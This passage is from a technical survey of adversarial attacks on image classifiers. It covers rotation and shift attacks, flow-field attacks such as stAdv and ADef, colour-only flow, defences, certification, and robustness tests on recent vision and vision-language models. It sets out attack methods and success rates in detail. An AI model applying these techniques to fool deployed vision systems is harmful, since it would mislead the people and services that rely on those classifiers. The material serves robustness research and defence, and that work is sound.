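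The attacker has to keep the noise within the cap during the search. When Shirian and colleagues ran one attack without a cap and clipped the peaks afterwards, it succeeded on 4% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 92% when they projected onto both limits after every step. Clipping at the end discards most of the noise, whereas an attack that meets the cap at every step can move the noise to other values.

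Shirian and colleagues also checked that the capped attacks were not simply using less noise. When they compared capped and uncapped noise of the same l1 size on ImageNet, the typical largest change was 0.016 with the cap and 0.457 without it. Two computed measures of visual similarity also favoured the capped versions, but they say this does not establish that people would fail to notice the changes.

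One of their results shows that a single run of an l1 attack can make a model look considerably more robust than it is. Against a transformer trained on ImageNet, an uncapped attack succeeded on 63.5% of pictures, while the same attack with a cap of 32 grey levels succeeded on 78.75%. Any noise allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed many adversarial examples. In a similar comparison on another ImageNet model, with a cap of 64 grey levels, repeating the search five times reduced the gap from 4 percentage points to 2. The tight clustering of losses that Mądry and colleagues found in l-infinity balls therefore does not automatically carry over to l1.

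Adversarially trained models showed no common pattern. For a model trained against l1 noise, a cap of 32 grey levels barely reduced the attack's success. For two models trained against l-infinity noise, every cap reduced one attack's success too much, while another attack, which succeeded less often even without a cap, remained effective enough with caps of 64 and 4 grey levels. One plausible explanation is that l-infinity training had already blocked many of the small, widespread changes, so the stronger attack depended on large ones.

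## Rotating and shifting an image

An attacker who rotates and shifts a picture chooses only three numbers: an angle θ, a sideways shift δu and a vertical shift δv. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that this attack can cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 93% to 3%. Their most effective version tried hundreds of combinations on each picture, without using gradients.

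### How a computer rotates a picture

Let (u, v) be the position of a pixel, measured from the centre of the picture. The transformation moves it to

u' = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v' = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

The shifts δu and δv are distances in pixels, whereas the noise δ in an additive attack is a change in pixel values. For example, a rotation of 30 degrees followed by a shift of one pixel to the right moves a pixel 10 places to the right of the centre to u' = 8.66 + 1 = 9.66 and v' = 5.

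The new picture needs a value at every whole-number position, but pixels rarely land exactly on one. The computer therefore works backwards. For each position in the new picture, it finds the matching point in the original, which usually lies between four pixels, and takes a weighted average of those four. This method is called bilinear interpolation. If the point lies a fraction a of the way from left to right and a fraction b of the way from top to bottom, its value is

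(1 − a)(1 − b)P + a(1 − b)Q + (1 − a)bR + abS,

where P and Q are the upper left and upper right pixels, and R and S are the lower left and lower right ones. For a = 0.25 and b = 0.5, the weights are 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125, so pixels with values 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 give a new value of 0.4.

An average of valid pixel values is also valid, so the attacker doesn't have to clip the result, though averaging slightly blurs fine detail. The weights vary continuously with the angle and the two shifts, so a white-box attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these three parameters and follow it, as in an additive attack. Some positions in the new picture correspond to points outside the original, and Engstrom and colleagues filled these with black.

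Trying two values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture would produce about 10^925 pictures, so an additive attacker needs some guide such as the gradient. Rotating and shifting takes only three parameters, so an attacker can cover the whole permitted range with a few hundred tries. The attacker also has far less control, because every pixel must move by the same rule.

### The smallest transformation that changes the label

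Engstrom and colleagues credit *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) with first observing that small rotations and shifts fool neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Fawzi and Frossard looked for the smallest transformation that changes a classifier's label, which requires a way to compare the sizes of different transformations, such as a rotation and a shift.

The l2 distance between the original and the altered picture does not work as a measure of how far a picture has been shifted or rotated. Once a shape no longer overlaps its old position, moving or turning it further does not increase the distance, so a short shift can have the same l2 distance as a long shift combined with a large rotation. Fawzi and Frossard instead treated the transformation as a series of small steps and added up the l2 distances between successive steps. They defined the size of a transformation as the total along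 the shortest such path, divided by the norm of the picture. Their program started from the unaltered picture and worked outwards through a grid of transformations until the label changed.

They tried this on a CIFAR-10 network that misclassified 22.7% of ordinary test pictures, allowing combinations of rotation, shift and rescaling. They judged the change "hardly perceptible" for pictures of average or below-average resistance. But their grid moved in steps of 9 degrees, so any rotation was at least 9 degrees, which a viewer comparing the two versions at a reasonable size would probably notice.

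### Random, gradient and grid search

Engstrom and colleagues fixed the limits in advance and looked for any failure within them. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of roughly 10% of the picture's size, which came to 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet. They compared three searches:

- The grid search tried 31 angles, 2 degrees apart, with five sideways and five vertical shifts, for a total of 775 combinations.
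- The worst-of-10 search drew ten random combinations and kept the one on which the network did worst.
- The gradient search started from a random combination and took 200 steps of projected gradient descent. Each step was 1% of the parameter range, so the search could have crossed the whole range twice.

They ran these attacks on ordinary networks for each dataset. The table also shows accuracy after a single random transformation.

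| Accuracy of ordinary networks | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy about as much as one random guess. Ten random guesses reduced it far more, and the grid search reduced it further still. The grid search results are upper bounds on robust accuracy, since a finer grid could find failures between the points tested.

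Ten random tries work well because, for a significant minority of pictures, 20% or more of the 775 combinations fooled the network. For most pictures, only a small share did. If 20% of combinations fool the network, ten tries have an 89% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% do, the chance is about 10%, and the attacker needs to search the full grid.

Rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts did. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 66% under a grid of shifts alone and 25% under a grid of rotations alone. Combining the two mattered most on MNIST, where accuracy was 90% with shifts alone, 71% with rotations alone, and 26% with both.

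The random and grid searches need only the network's outputs, so they work as black-box attacks. Recent black-box methods for additive noise typically need up to 1,000 queries per image, while the worst-of-10 attack uses ten queries, all chosen in advance.

### Why the gradient misleads the attacker

To see why gradient search failed, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the network's loss on individual pictures against the angle and the sideways shift. For photographs, the loss surface had many separate peaks, many of them low. An attacker who climbs from a random starting point tends to get stuck on a low peak, where the network still gives the right label. The MNIST surfaces had fewer peaks, but they had large flat areas where the gradient gives no direction. The angles that fooled an ImageNet network formed scattered groups, so the network might mislabel a picture rotated by 8 degrees, label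 it correctly at 12 and mislabel it again at 20.

Additive attacks also face many local maxima, but Mądry and colleagues found that these have almost the same loss, so it hardly matters which one the attacker reaches. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that having few parameters makes the uneven surface harder to overcome. When changing one value doesn't help, an attacker with thousands of independent values can usually make progress by changing others, while an attacker with only three can get stuck at a point where no small change helps.

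Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, had more success with gradients. Their algorithm, ManiFool, computes the gradient for the pixel values at each step and keeps only the part that a small rotation, shift or rescaling could produce. On 1,000 MNIST digits, the combined rotations and shifts it found were on average about 5% larger than those from Fawzi and Frossard's grid method. ManiFool took 3.6 seconds per digit, compared with 23.9 for the grid method.

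The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kanbak and colleagues compared their method with grid search only on MNIST, where gradient search also helped Engstrom and colleagues somewhat. Kanbak and colleagues also set no fixed limit on the size of the transformation, so their search could continue after Engstrom and colleagues would have counted the attack as a failure. Neither comparison gives a reason to trust gradient search on photographs when the size of the transformation is limited.

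### Checking the black borders

Rotating a picture inside a fixed frame cuts off its corners and adds black areas, so the networks might have failed because part of the object was missing. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues placed each picture on a larger black canvas, where no transformation could cut any of it off, and trained new networks on these padded pictures. The grid search still reduced accuracy from 92% to 7% on CIFAR-10 and from 74% to 15% on ImageNet, so lost content does not explain the failures.

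They also filled the empty areas with a mirror image of the picture instead of black. Under the grid search, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 5.4% with mirrored borders and 8.1% with black ones. The main experiment gives 2.8% for what should be the same black-border test, so small differences between these figures mean little.

The borders did affect what networks learned from training. A network trained on randomly rotated and shifted pictures with black borders kept 60% accuracy under the grid search with black borders but only 41% with mirrored ones, so part of its apparent robustness to rotation was specific to black borders.

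### Training and voting as defences

Engstrom and colleagues tested several kinds of training against the grid search. The simplest applied a random rotation and shift to each training picture. This solved most of the problem on MNIST and helped greatly on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it raised accuracy under attack by less than two points and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by ten.

Proper adversarial training would need the worst transformation of every training picture, and searching a full grid for it would make training hundreds of times slower. The researchers therefore used worst-of-10 training, which applies ten random transformations to each picture and trains the network on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as ordinary training. On ImageNet, worst-of-10 training raised accuracy under the grid search from 31% to 53% without reducing accuracy on unaltered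 pictures.

Their other defence, voting, requires no retraining. The system makes several copies of the picture it receives, randomly rotating each by up to 15 degrees and shifting it by up to 5%, then classifies the copies and returns the most common label. The network misclassifies most pictures at only a few angles, so it often labels the majority of copies correctly. Voting did little for networks that were already fragile. It raised the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack from 3% to only 8%, and lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 93% to 80%. It worked much better when combined with worst-of-10 training.

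| Accuracy under the grid search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Adversarial training on l-infinity noise | 1.2% | 6.0% | not reported |
| Random rotations and shifts | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 training | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |
| Worst-of-10 training on a wider range, with voting | 98.5% | 81.5% | 56.2% |

Networks trained to resist l-infinity noise still had almost no defence against rotations and shifts. On MNIST, such a network did far worse than an ordinary one because of shifts. Its accuracy was 34% under a grid of shifts alone, compared with 90% for the ordinary network, while the two were nearly equal under rotations alone.

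Kanbak and colleagues also found that training on worst-case transformations improves robustness more than training on random ones. They continued training a trained CIFAR-10 network on transformations found by ManiFool. After one extra pass through the data, the average size of the smallest transformation that fooled the network rose from 1.13 to 1.78. Random transformations of comparable size raised it to 1.55, and an extra pass on unaltered pictures left it at 1.10.

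### Can people see the rotation?

Engstrom and colleagues describe their limits as "relatively small" and chosen to keep the pictures visually similar. A rotation of 30 degrees almost always preserves the label, but it is plainly visible. In a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, it moves the middle of each edge about 77 pixels, a quarter of the picture's width. Anyone who saw both versions could tell them apart. Someone who saw only the altered version would notice the tilt and the black corners, but might attribute them to careless photography or a faulty scanner. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) also objects that these transformations are usually large enough to notice, and calls for an explicit limit that keeps the altered picture indistinguishable from the original.

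Other researchers have used tighter limits. Jordan and colleagues allow rotations of up to 7.5 degrees. A rotation of that size still moves the middle of an edge about 20 pixels in the same photograph, but it is much less likely to arouse suspicion because many people hold a camera slightly crooked.

Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, allowed rotations of up to 10 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. They reported the average share of these transformations that fooled a network, so their figures describe typical transformations rather than the worst ones. The share was 6.2% for an ordinary MNIST network and 6.8% for an ordinary ImageNet network. Among networks designed so that their internal features rotate with the image, one lowered the MNIST share to 3.4% and another raised it to 20.5%.

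Dumont and colleagues' figure of 88.4% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network is hard to accept. The CIFAR-10 network that Engstrom and colleagues tested made errors on only 39% of pictures after a random transformation, even though the rotations could be three times as large. Dumont and colleagues also noticed that no bird picture changed its label under more than 20% of the transformations. A network that labelled almost every transformed picture "bird" would produce both this result and the 88.4% figure, so the figure may come from a fault in the test.

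A one-pixel shift comes much closer to being indistinguishable. A rotation would have to be smaller than 0.4 degrees to move the edge of a 299-pixel photograph by only one pixel. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that an imperceptible change of this general kind, identical for every picture, fooled networks of the time in 30% of cases.

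### Tests on newer models

Later networks were trained on far more pictures, which might have made them less sensitive to small shifts. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They cut a window of 224 by 224 pixels from a slightly larger picture and let an attacker move the window by a few pixels. Each one-pixel move sideways removes a column of pixels from one edge and adds a new one at the other, as when a camera turns slightly.

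With a shift of at most one pixel, the attacker could change the label that DINOv2 gave to 6.5% of the photographs and the label that OpenCLIP gave to 14.6%. Both are large models trained on huge collections of pictures. For ResNet-50, an older network design, the figure was 13.6%. With shifts of up to 9 pixels, the figures rose to 16% for DINOv2, 35% for OpenCLIP and 30% for ResNet-50. DINOv2 was therefore about half as fragile as ResNet-50, but OpenCLIP was slightly more fragile, so a huge training set does not reliably solve the problem.

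Shifman and Weiss put more emphasis on a higher figure, the roughly 40% of pictures whose internal description in the models changed significantly after a one-pixel shift. They counted a change as significant if it altered which of 1,300 other pictures of the same class was the closest match. This is a demanding test for the models, because a tiny difference can change which picture is closest when two match almost equally well. The label figures are a better guide to whether the attack would cause an error.

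They also propose a defence that needs no retraining. A fixed formula scores every smaller window within the picture, and the network receives only the window with the highest score. If the whole picture shifts by a pixel, the same window usually still scores highest, so the network receives exactly the same input. For DINOv2, a one-pixel shift could change 6.5% of labels without the defence and 1.3% with it, while ordinary accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%.

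The most recent tests involve vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of alteration to the pictures given to open models from four families. It describes the models as "semantically strong but spatially fragile", because enlarging or warping a picture could lower scores by up to 34 percentage points, while heavy noise often did little harm. On a test of general visual questions, flipping the picture vertically did more damage than 39 of the 42 adjustable alterations, including rotation, did at their strongest setting. Some of that loss may occur because flipping a picture can change the correct answer to a question about what is above or below something.

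Two other benchmarks use larger rotations. *RotBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually recognized when a picture was upside down, but that every model tested had trouble telling a 90-degree rotation from a 270-degree one. This tests whether a model notices the rotation, and a model that doesn't could still name the object correctly. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) found that many vision-language models could read text in a picture rotated by 180 degrees, but almost never correctly predicted how the rotated picture would look when shown only the original.

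In all three benchmarks, the researchers chose the alterations without searching for the most harmful one for each picture. Such tests can miss a serious weakness. The CIFAR-10 network that Engstrom and colleagues attacked still classified 61% of pictures correctly after one random transformation, but only 3% when the attacker could choose among 775 transformations.

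## Bending an image with a flow field

Unlike a rotation, which moves every pixel by the same rule, a flow field gives each pixel its own small displacement, so an attacker can bend one part of a picture and leave the rest in place. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known attack of this kind, stAdv. Because the attacker again has thousands of numbers to adjust, gradient search works well, and stAdv fooled ordinary networks on almost every picture.

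### How the attack moves a pixel

For each position (u, v) in the new picture, the attacker chooses a flow vector (Δu, Δv). That position gets the original picture's value at (u + Δu, v + Δv), computed by bilinear interpolation as for a rotation.

Suppose a pixel on the edge of a dark object has the value 20, and the pixel to its right, in the bright background, has the value 220. With a flow vector of (0.4, 0), the first pixel's new value is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 220 = 100. A displacement of 0.4 pixels across an edge of 200 grey levels changes the value by 80. In a patch of clear sky where both pixels have the value 180, the same displacement changes nothing. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows a change of 8 levels in both places. At the edge, a displacement of 0.04 pixels produces that change.

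Jordan and colleagues write the general case as a sum of differences. Let P be the pixel's own value, and let Q, R and S be the values of its horizontal, vertical and diagonal neighbours on the side towards which the flow vector points. If the source lies a fraction a of a pixel away horizontally and b vertically, the value changes by

a(1 − b)(Q − P) + (1 − a)b(R − P) + ab(S − P).

Every term contains a difference between neighbouring pixels, so flow has a large effect at the borders of objects and little in flat backgrounds. Consistent with this, displacements in the stAdv experiments were usually larger near edges. In a photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the flow fell on the bike, although the scene contained other objects.

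### The two losses

The attacker chooses a target label t and looks for the flow field f that minimizes

L_adv(x, f) + τ · L_flow(f).

The first term, the misclassification loss, is Carlini and Wagner's measure of how far the logit of t trails the highest other logit. The second term, the flow loss, penalizes neighbouring pixels that move differently:

L_flow(f) = sum over all pixels p and their neighbours q of √((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²).

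The weight τ determines how much smoothness the attacker will give up for progress towards the target label. Suppose one pixel moves by 0.4 while its four neighbours stay still. Each of the four differences is 0.4 and appears twice in the sum, so the flow loss is 3.2. With τ = 0.05, the value Xiao and colleagues used in their main experiments, the move adds a penalty of 0.16. It lowers the total loss only if it closes the gap between the logits by more than 0.16.

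If all pixels move together, whether by 0.4 or by ten pixels, the differences between their displacements are zero and so is the flow loss. An abrupt change in the flow adds no more loss than a gradual one of the same total size, because the loss adds up distances without squaring them. For example, a displacement that rises from 0 to 0.4 in one jump adds the same loss as one that rises by 0.1 at each of four pixels.

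Xiao and colleagues minimized the total with L-BFGS, a standard optimizer that uses successive gradients to estimate how the slope is changing. For more examples in an appendix, they searched values of τ from 0.0005 to 0.05 to find the smallest deformation that still fooled the network.

### Results on ordinary and adversarially trained networks

The attack succeeded on 99.95%, 99.98% and 100% of digits against three ordinary MNIST networks. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 99.56% of images against ResNet-32 and 98.84% against the much larger wide ResNet-34.

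Xiao and colleagues then tested the same five designs after adversarial training on noise of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10. They trained each design in three ways: on one-step sign noise, on noise made with the help of other networks (ensemble adversarial training), and on PGD noise. Across the 15 combinations of design and training, stAdv succeeded on 28% to 50% of pictures. The table gives the results for the networks trained on PGD noise.

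| Attack success after PGD training | One-step sign method | Carlini and Wagner | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network A | 4.4% | 3.0% | 48.4% |
| MNIST, network B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 49.8% |
| MNIST, network C | 2.1% | 1.0% | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 14.9% | 13.9% | 31.6% |

The gap is most convincing on MNIST, where neither noise attack exceeded 9% in any combination. On CIFAR-10, the comparison probably makes stAdv look better than it should, because it omits PGD. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassified 54% of images under 20 steps of PGD within the same budget. However, that figure includes images the network would get wrong without an attack, and it comes from an untargeted attack, which is easier.

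For ImageNet, the evidence that stAdv can fool adversarially trained networks comes from a single photograph of a cinema. One such network labelled it correctly after both noise attacks but labelled it a "missile" after stAdv. A heat map of the regions that contributed most to the label highlighted the building after the noise attacks but only its tower after stAdv.

### What people saw in two seconds

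To test whether the altered photographs looked natural, Xiao and colleagues recruited 93 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The researchers altered 600 photographs from an ImageNet-compatible dataset. Each participant saw an altered photograph beside its original for two seconds, then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. Each person could judge at most 50 pairs, and the group gave 2,740 answers in total, about five per pair.

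Participants chose the altered photograph 47.01% of the time, with a stated margin of 1.96 points. If they had seen no difference, they would be expected to choose it 50% of the time. The three-point gap is small but probably real, since chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large in 2,740 answers. If participants recognized the altered photograph in some pairs and guessed in the others, they recognized it in about 6% of pairs.

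The human test does not establish that people would overlook the deformations that defeated the adversarially trained networks. The participants judged realism, and two photographs can look equally realistic while differing visibly. The time limit also made small distortions harder to find. In addition, the photographs were 299 pixels wide, whereas the results against adversarially trained networks come almost entirely from pictures 28 or 32 pixels wide. A one-pixel displacement is about 0.3% of a photograph's width but more than 3% of a CIFAR-10 picture's.

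### Blurring the picture first

A simple defence replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 block around it before the picture reaches the network. If noise raises one pixel and lowers the next, averaging largely cancels the two changes. A smooth flow field shifts neighbouring pixels in nearly the same way, so averaging probably cancels less of its effect.

After blurring, the MNIST networks correctly labelled 59%, 64% and 80% of the stAdv digits, and the CIFAR-10 networks 45% and 50% of the pictures. Xiao and colleagues compare these figures with about 70% for the one-step sign method and about 80% for the Carlini and Wagner attack. Only one network, the MNIST network at 80%, recovered as well from stAdv as networks do from the Carlini and Wagner attack.

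The defence failed when Xiao and colleagues added the averaging step to the front of the network as an extra layer and ran stAdv on the combined system. The attack could then use gradients computed through the blur, and it succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

### Limiting the displacement

The noise attacks in these comparisons had to stay within a fixed limit, but stAdv only had a penalty term, so it could use a flow of any size if the gain in the logits was large enough. The success rates of 28% to 50% therefore do not correspond to any stated limit on the flow and cannot be converted into robust accuracy.

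The stAdv attack does not need unlimited displacements to be effective. Jordan and colleagues kept the flow loss with τ = 0.05 and capped each displacement at 1.6 pixels. The attack still reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 92.4% to 1.75%. It reduced the accuracy of a network trained on PGD noise from 81.3% to 14.0%, while noise of up to 8 grey levels reduced it to 38.1%.

A flow limit of 1.6 pixels may not be equivalent to a noise limit of 8 grey levels. Jordan and colleagues compared the two attacks on a network trained against both and measured the changes with LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal features and designed to follow human judgements of similarity. Flow reduced accuracy to 24.3%, and noise reduced it to 36.1%. But the average LPIPS distance was about 1.8 times as large for flow as for noise, and SSIM, a second computed measure, gave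 a ratio of about two.

### ADef

*ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) introduced a different flow attack that searches directly for a small deformation. It adapts the noise attack DeepFool and, like DeepFool, treats the network as linear at each step.

For each pixel, ADef multiplies two slopes. The first is how fast the gap between the wrong label's score and the true label's score closes as the pixel's value changes. The second is how fast the pixel's value changes with position in the image. Their product measures how much moving the pixel would close the gap. In a flat region the second slope is zero, so ADef leaves the pixel where it is.

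Suppose the gap is 3 and only two displacements matter, with products of 2 and 1. The attack makes the displacements proportional to the products and scales them to close the gap. The scale is 3/(2² + 1²) = 0.6, so the displacements are 1.2 and 0.6 pixels, which close the gap because 2 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.6 = 3. The network is not linear, so ADef deforms the picture, recomputes the slopes and repeats until the label changes. It took four to seven rounds on average.

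Alaifari and colleagues measured a deformation by the farthest distance any pixel moved, and counted an attack as successful only if that distance was at most 3 pixels. They tested two MNIST networks and two ImageNet networks.

| Ordinary network | Success rate | Average longest displacement | Average largest change in a pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | 99.9% | 1.20 pixels | 0.75 |
| MNIST-B | 99.5% | 1.08 pixels | 0.77 |
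| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 98.9% | 0.60 pixels | 0.20 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 99.8% | 0.56 pixels | 0.19 |

On ImageNet, displacements of little more than half a pixel changed some pixel values by about 50 grey levels, well above the 2 grey levels that Alaifari and colleagues give as a common l-infinity budget for that dataset. They describe the deformed photographs as not visibly different from the originals, but did not test this on people. On MNIST, some deformed digits began to resemble the wrong class. In one case, the top of a 4 curved slightly towards the shape of a 9, which made the correct label less certain.

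ADef succeeded less often than stAdv against networks adversarially trained on noise. For the PGD-trained networks MNIST-A and MNIST-B, it succeeded on 6.7% and 20.4% of digits. MNIST-B has the same design as network C in the stAdv experiments, where stAdv succeeded on 28.1%. The limit of 3 pixels may account for part of the difference, or ADef may be a weaker attack on networks of this kind.

Training on ADef's own deformations gave less protection than training on noise. ADef still fooled the networks trained this way on 54% and 45% of digits, and PGD fooled them every time. Alaifari and colleagues caution that a firm conclusion would require similar tests on ImageNet.

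### Smooth bending and local shuffling

Sun, Li and Lin (2021) found in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* that flow attacks tend to shuffle pixels within small regions rather than smoothly bending whole shapes, whatever the value of τ. They suggest this happens because shuffling pixels where colours change sharply is enough to fool a network, and because nothing in the attack's formula refers to shapes. The formula for a rotation, by contrast, moves the whole picture together.

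To test how much the attacks depend on this roughness, ADef can smooth the flow with a Gaussian filter, which averages each displacement with those around it. A wider filter averages over a larger area. On Inception-v3, the success rate was 99.1% without smoothing, 95.9% with a width of 2 pixels, 86.7% with 4 and 67.5% with 8. The average longest displacement rose from 0.53 to 1.17 pixels, so smooth deformations can still fool the network but have to be larger. Alaifari and colleagues add that the limit of 3 pixels may be too strict for smooth flows on large photographs, where a longer displacement can still be hard to see.

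Sun and colleagues replaced the flow loss with a hard limit on the displacements, so that they could run the attack like PGD and combine it with rotations. This limits how far each pixel moves, but neighbouring pixels can still move in opposite directions. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2020) shows that moving every pixel independently by at most one pixel can make a picture visibly pixelated.

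They therefore use two hard limits, one on each displacement and one on the difference between neighbouring displacements. The second limit rules out the sharp jumps that the flow loss allows. Only the first limit constrains a shift of the whole picture, because every displacement is then the same.

Fixed limits also make it possible to prove that a network keeps the correct label under every permitted flow field, whereas a failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. To build such a proof, called a certificate, Ruoss and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take and follow these ranges through the network. If the true label has the highest score throughout the resulting ranges, no permitted flow can change the label.

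Limiting how much the displacements of neighbouring pixels may differ can decide whether the proof succeeds. In a worked example with two pixels, each may move by up to half a pixel in each direction. Without a limit on neighbours, the method's lower bound on the true label's score minus the other label's score is −0.125, which is too low to prove that the label stays the same. If the two displacements may differ by at most 0.25, this bound rises to 0.0625, which is positive and therefore proves that the label stays the same.

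### Moving only the colours

People notice distortions in brightness more easily than distortions in colour, so image compression stores colour in less detail. Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, used this difference in perception for flow attacks because they found that stAdv left visible distortions.

Their attack separates each picture into one brightness channel (luminance) and two colour channels (chrominance). Luminance is a weighted average of the red, green and blue values, 0.299 red + 0.587 green + 0.114 blue. The attack applies the flow field only to the colour channels, then recombines them with the original luminance. A pixel on the border between a red car and a green hedge can take on some of its neighbour's colour, but it keeps its own brightness. The attack uses no flow loss. An optional version limits each displacement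 to less than one pixel in each direction by passing it through the tanh function.

Aydin and colleagues tested both attacks by showing 77 participants ten photographs, each paired separately with an identical copy, a version altered by stAdv and a version altered by the colour attack. With no time limit, the participants said whether the second picture in each pair was the same or slightly distorted.

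| Pair shown | Answered "the same" |
|---|---|
| Original and identical copy | 87.01% |
| Original and colour-only flow | 77.53% |
| Original and stAdv | 50.51% |

The 50.51% for stAdv and the 47.01% in the earlier test have different benchmarks. In the earlier test, 50% meant that people could not tell the pictures apart. Here, the benchmark is the 87% of identical pairs that participants called the same. stAdv fell more than 36 points short of it. The colour attack fell 9.5 points short, so participants noticed some of its changes too.

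Aydin and colleagues used a small sample of ten photographs and their own reimplementation of stAdv. Their paper reports a total of 1,860 answers, but 77 people judging 30 pairs each would produce 2,310, and the percentages fit the larger number. Even so, the test compares stAdv pictures directly with unaltered pairs, and its results cast considerable doubt on the claim that people can hardly distinguish them from the originals.

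The colour attack worked nearly as well as stAdv on ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded on 98.1% of pictures, or 88.8% with displacements below one pixel, compared with 97.3% for stAdv. On a set of ImageNet-style photographs it succeeded on 96.1%, or 86.8% with displacements below one pixel, compared with 98.8% for stAdv. These results leave out pictures with little colour, which make up about 15% of the CIFAR-10 test set and 10% of the photographs.

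Aydin and colleagues also attacked three adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks, and their results reverse the ranking in the original stAdv study. On the network trained on PGD noise, stAdv succeeded on 27% of pictures, compared with 32% for the one-step sign method, 68% for the Carlini and Wagner attack and 67% for the colour attack. The noise attacks also beat stAdv on the other two networks. Whether flow gets past adversarial training more easily than noise therefore depends on the implementations and budgets.

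A follow-up, *Adversarial Image Generation by Spatial Transformation in Perceptual Colorspaces* (Aydin and Temizel, 2023), tested two other ways of separating brightness from colour. When the attack only had to make the target label the top prediction, colour-only flow succeeded on about 95% of pictures with either method. When the target's logit had to lead by 10, the success rates were 84% and 87%, falling to 47% and 53% if displacements also had to stay below one pixel. Ordinary flow, applied to all three colour values, succeeded on at least 99.7% of pictures in every case.

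At the larger margin and without a limit on displacement, the average LPIPS distance was about 0.02 for colour-only flow and 0.33 for ordinary flow. This gap overstates colour-only flow's advantage over stAdv, because Aydin and Temizel ran ordinary flow without stAdv's flow loss. In the 2021 tests on similar photographs, the distances were 0.009 for colour-only flow and 0.021 for stAdv.

Colour-only flow cannot change a greyscale picture and barely changes one with uniform colour. It can also leave visible marks at borders between red and grey, where the new combination of colour and brightness may fall outside the range a screen can display. Clipping the values back into range changes the brightness, which the attack is meant to preserve.

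Converting every picture to greyscale before classification would remove most of the attack's effect, but it would reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures from 93.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6% to 79.5% on the photographs. Aydin and Temizel suggest chroma subsampling as a gentler defence. It makes neighbouring pixels share colour values, as they already do in many JPEG files, so a small displacement would often give a pixel the colour it already has. They infer this from the attack's weaker results on compressed photographs and did not test the defence.

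## Hard cases between additive and non-additive

Every perturbation could be called additive, because any altered image equals the original plus some pixel differences. But adding noise is also a transformation, T(x; δ) = x + δ, whose parameters are the noise values. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (Zhang, Ruan et al., 2020) therefore describes non-additive perturbations as a generalization of additive ones.

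The objection is correct about finished images, but "additive" and "non-additive" describe attacks. The two kinds of attack differ in which variables the attacker searches over and which quantity has to stay small.

Even a small rotation can change some pixel values by almost the full range from black to white, so an l-infinity ball large enough to contain all small rotations would also contain a uniform grey square and pictures of different objects. The rotation can still be written as additive noise, but a norm bound loose enough to allow that noise no longer ensures that the perturbed image resembles the original.

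### Pictures that need both noise and flow

Jordan and colleagues proved that combining noise with a flow field produces pictures that neither can produce alone. Let ε be the noise budget in grey levels, and let d be the largest displacement the flow allows in each direction, which is at most one pixel. The theorem requires two pixels in the picture:

- a flat pixel p, which differs from each of its eight neighbours by less than ε/(2d);
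- a high-contrast pixel q, which differs from at least one of the four pixels directly beside, above or below it by more than ε/d.

With a noise budget of 8 grey levels and displacements of up to half a pixel, pixel p must differ from all its neighbours by less than 8 levels, and pixel q must differ from one of its neighbours by more than 16.

The proof compares the largest change each attack can make at these two pixels. Jordan and colleagues show that a flow changes p by at most 2d times its largest difference from a neighbour. Under the flatness condition, that is less than ε, so noise of size ε can give p a value that no permitted flow can reach. At q, moving the sampling point by d straight towards the contrasting neighbour changes the value by d times the difference, which is more than noise can change it because it exceeds ε. A picture with both changes therefore lies outside both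 sets.

The theorem as stated allows the difference at q to equal ε/d, but the proof works only if the difference is larger. When it equals ε/d, the flow changes q by exactly ε, which noise can also do.

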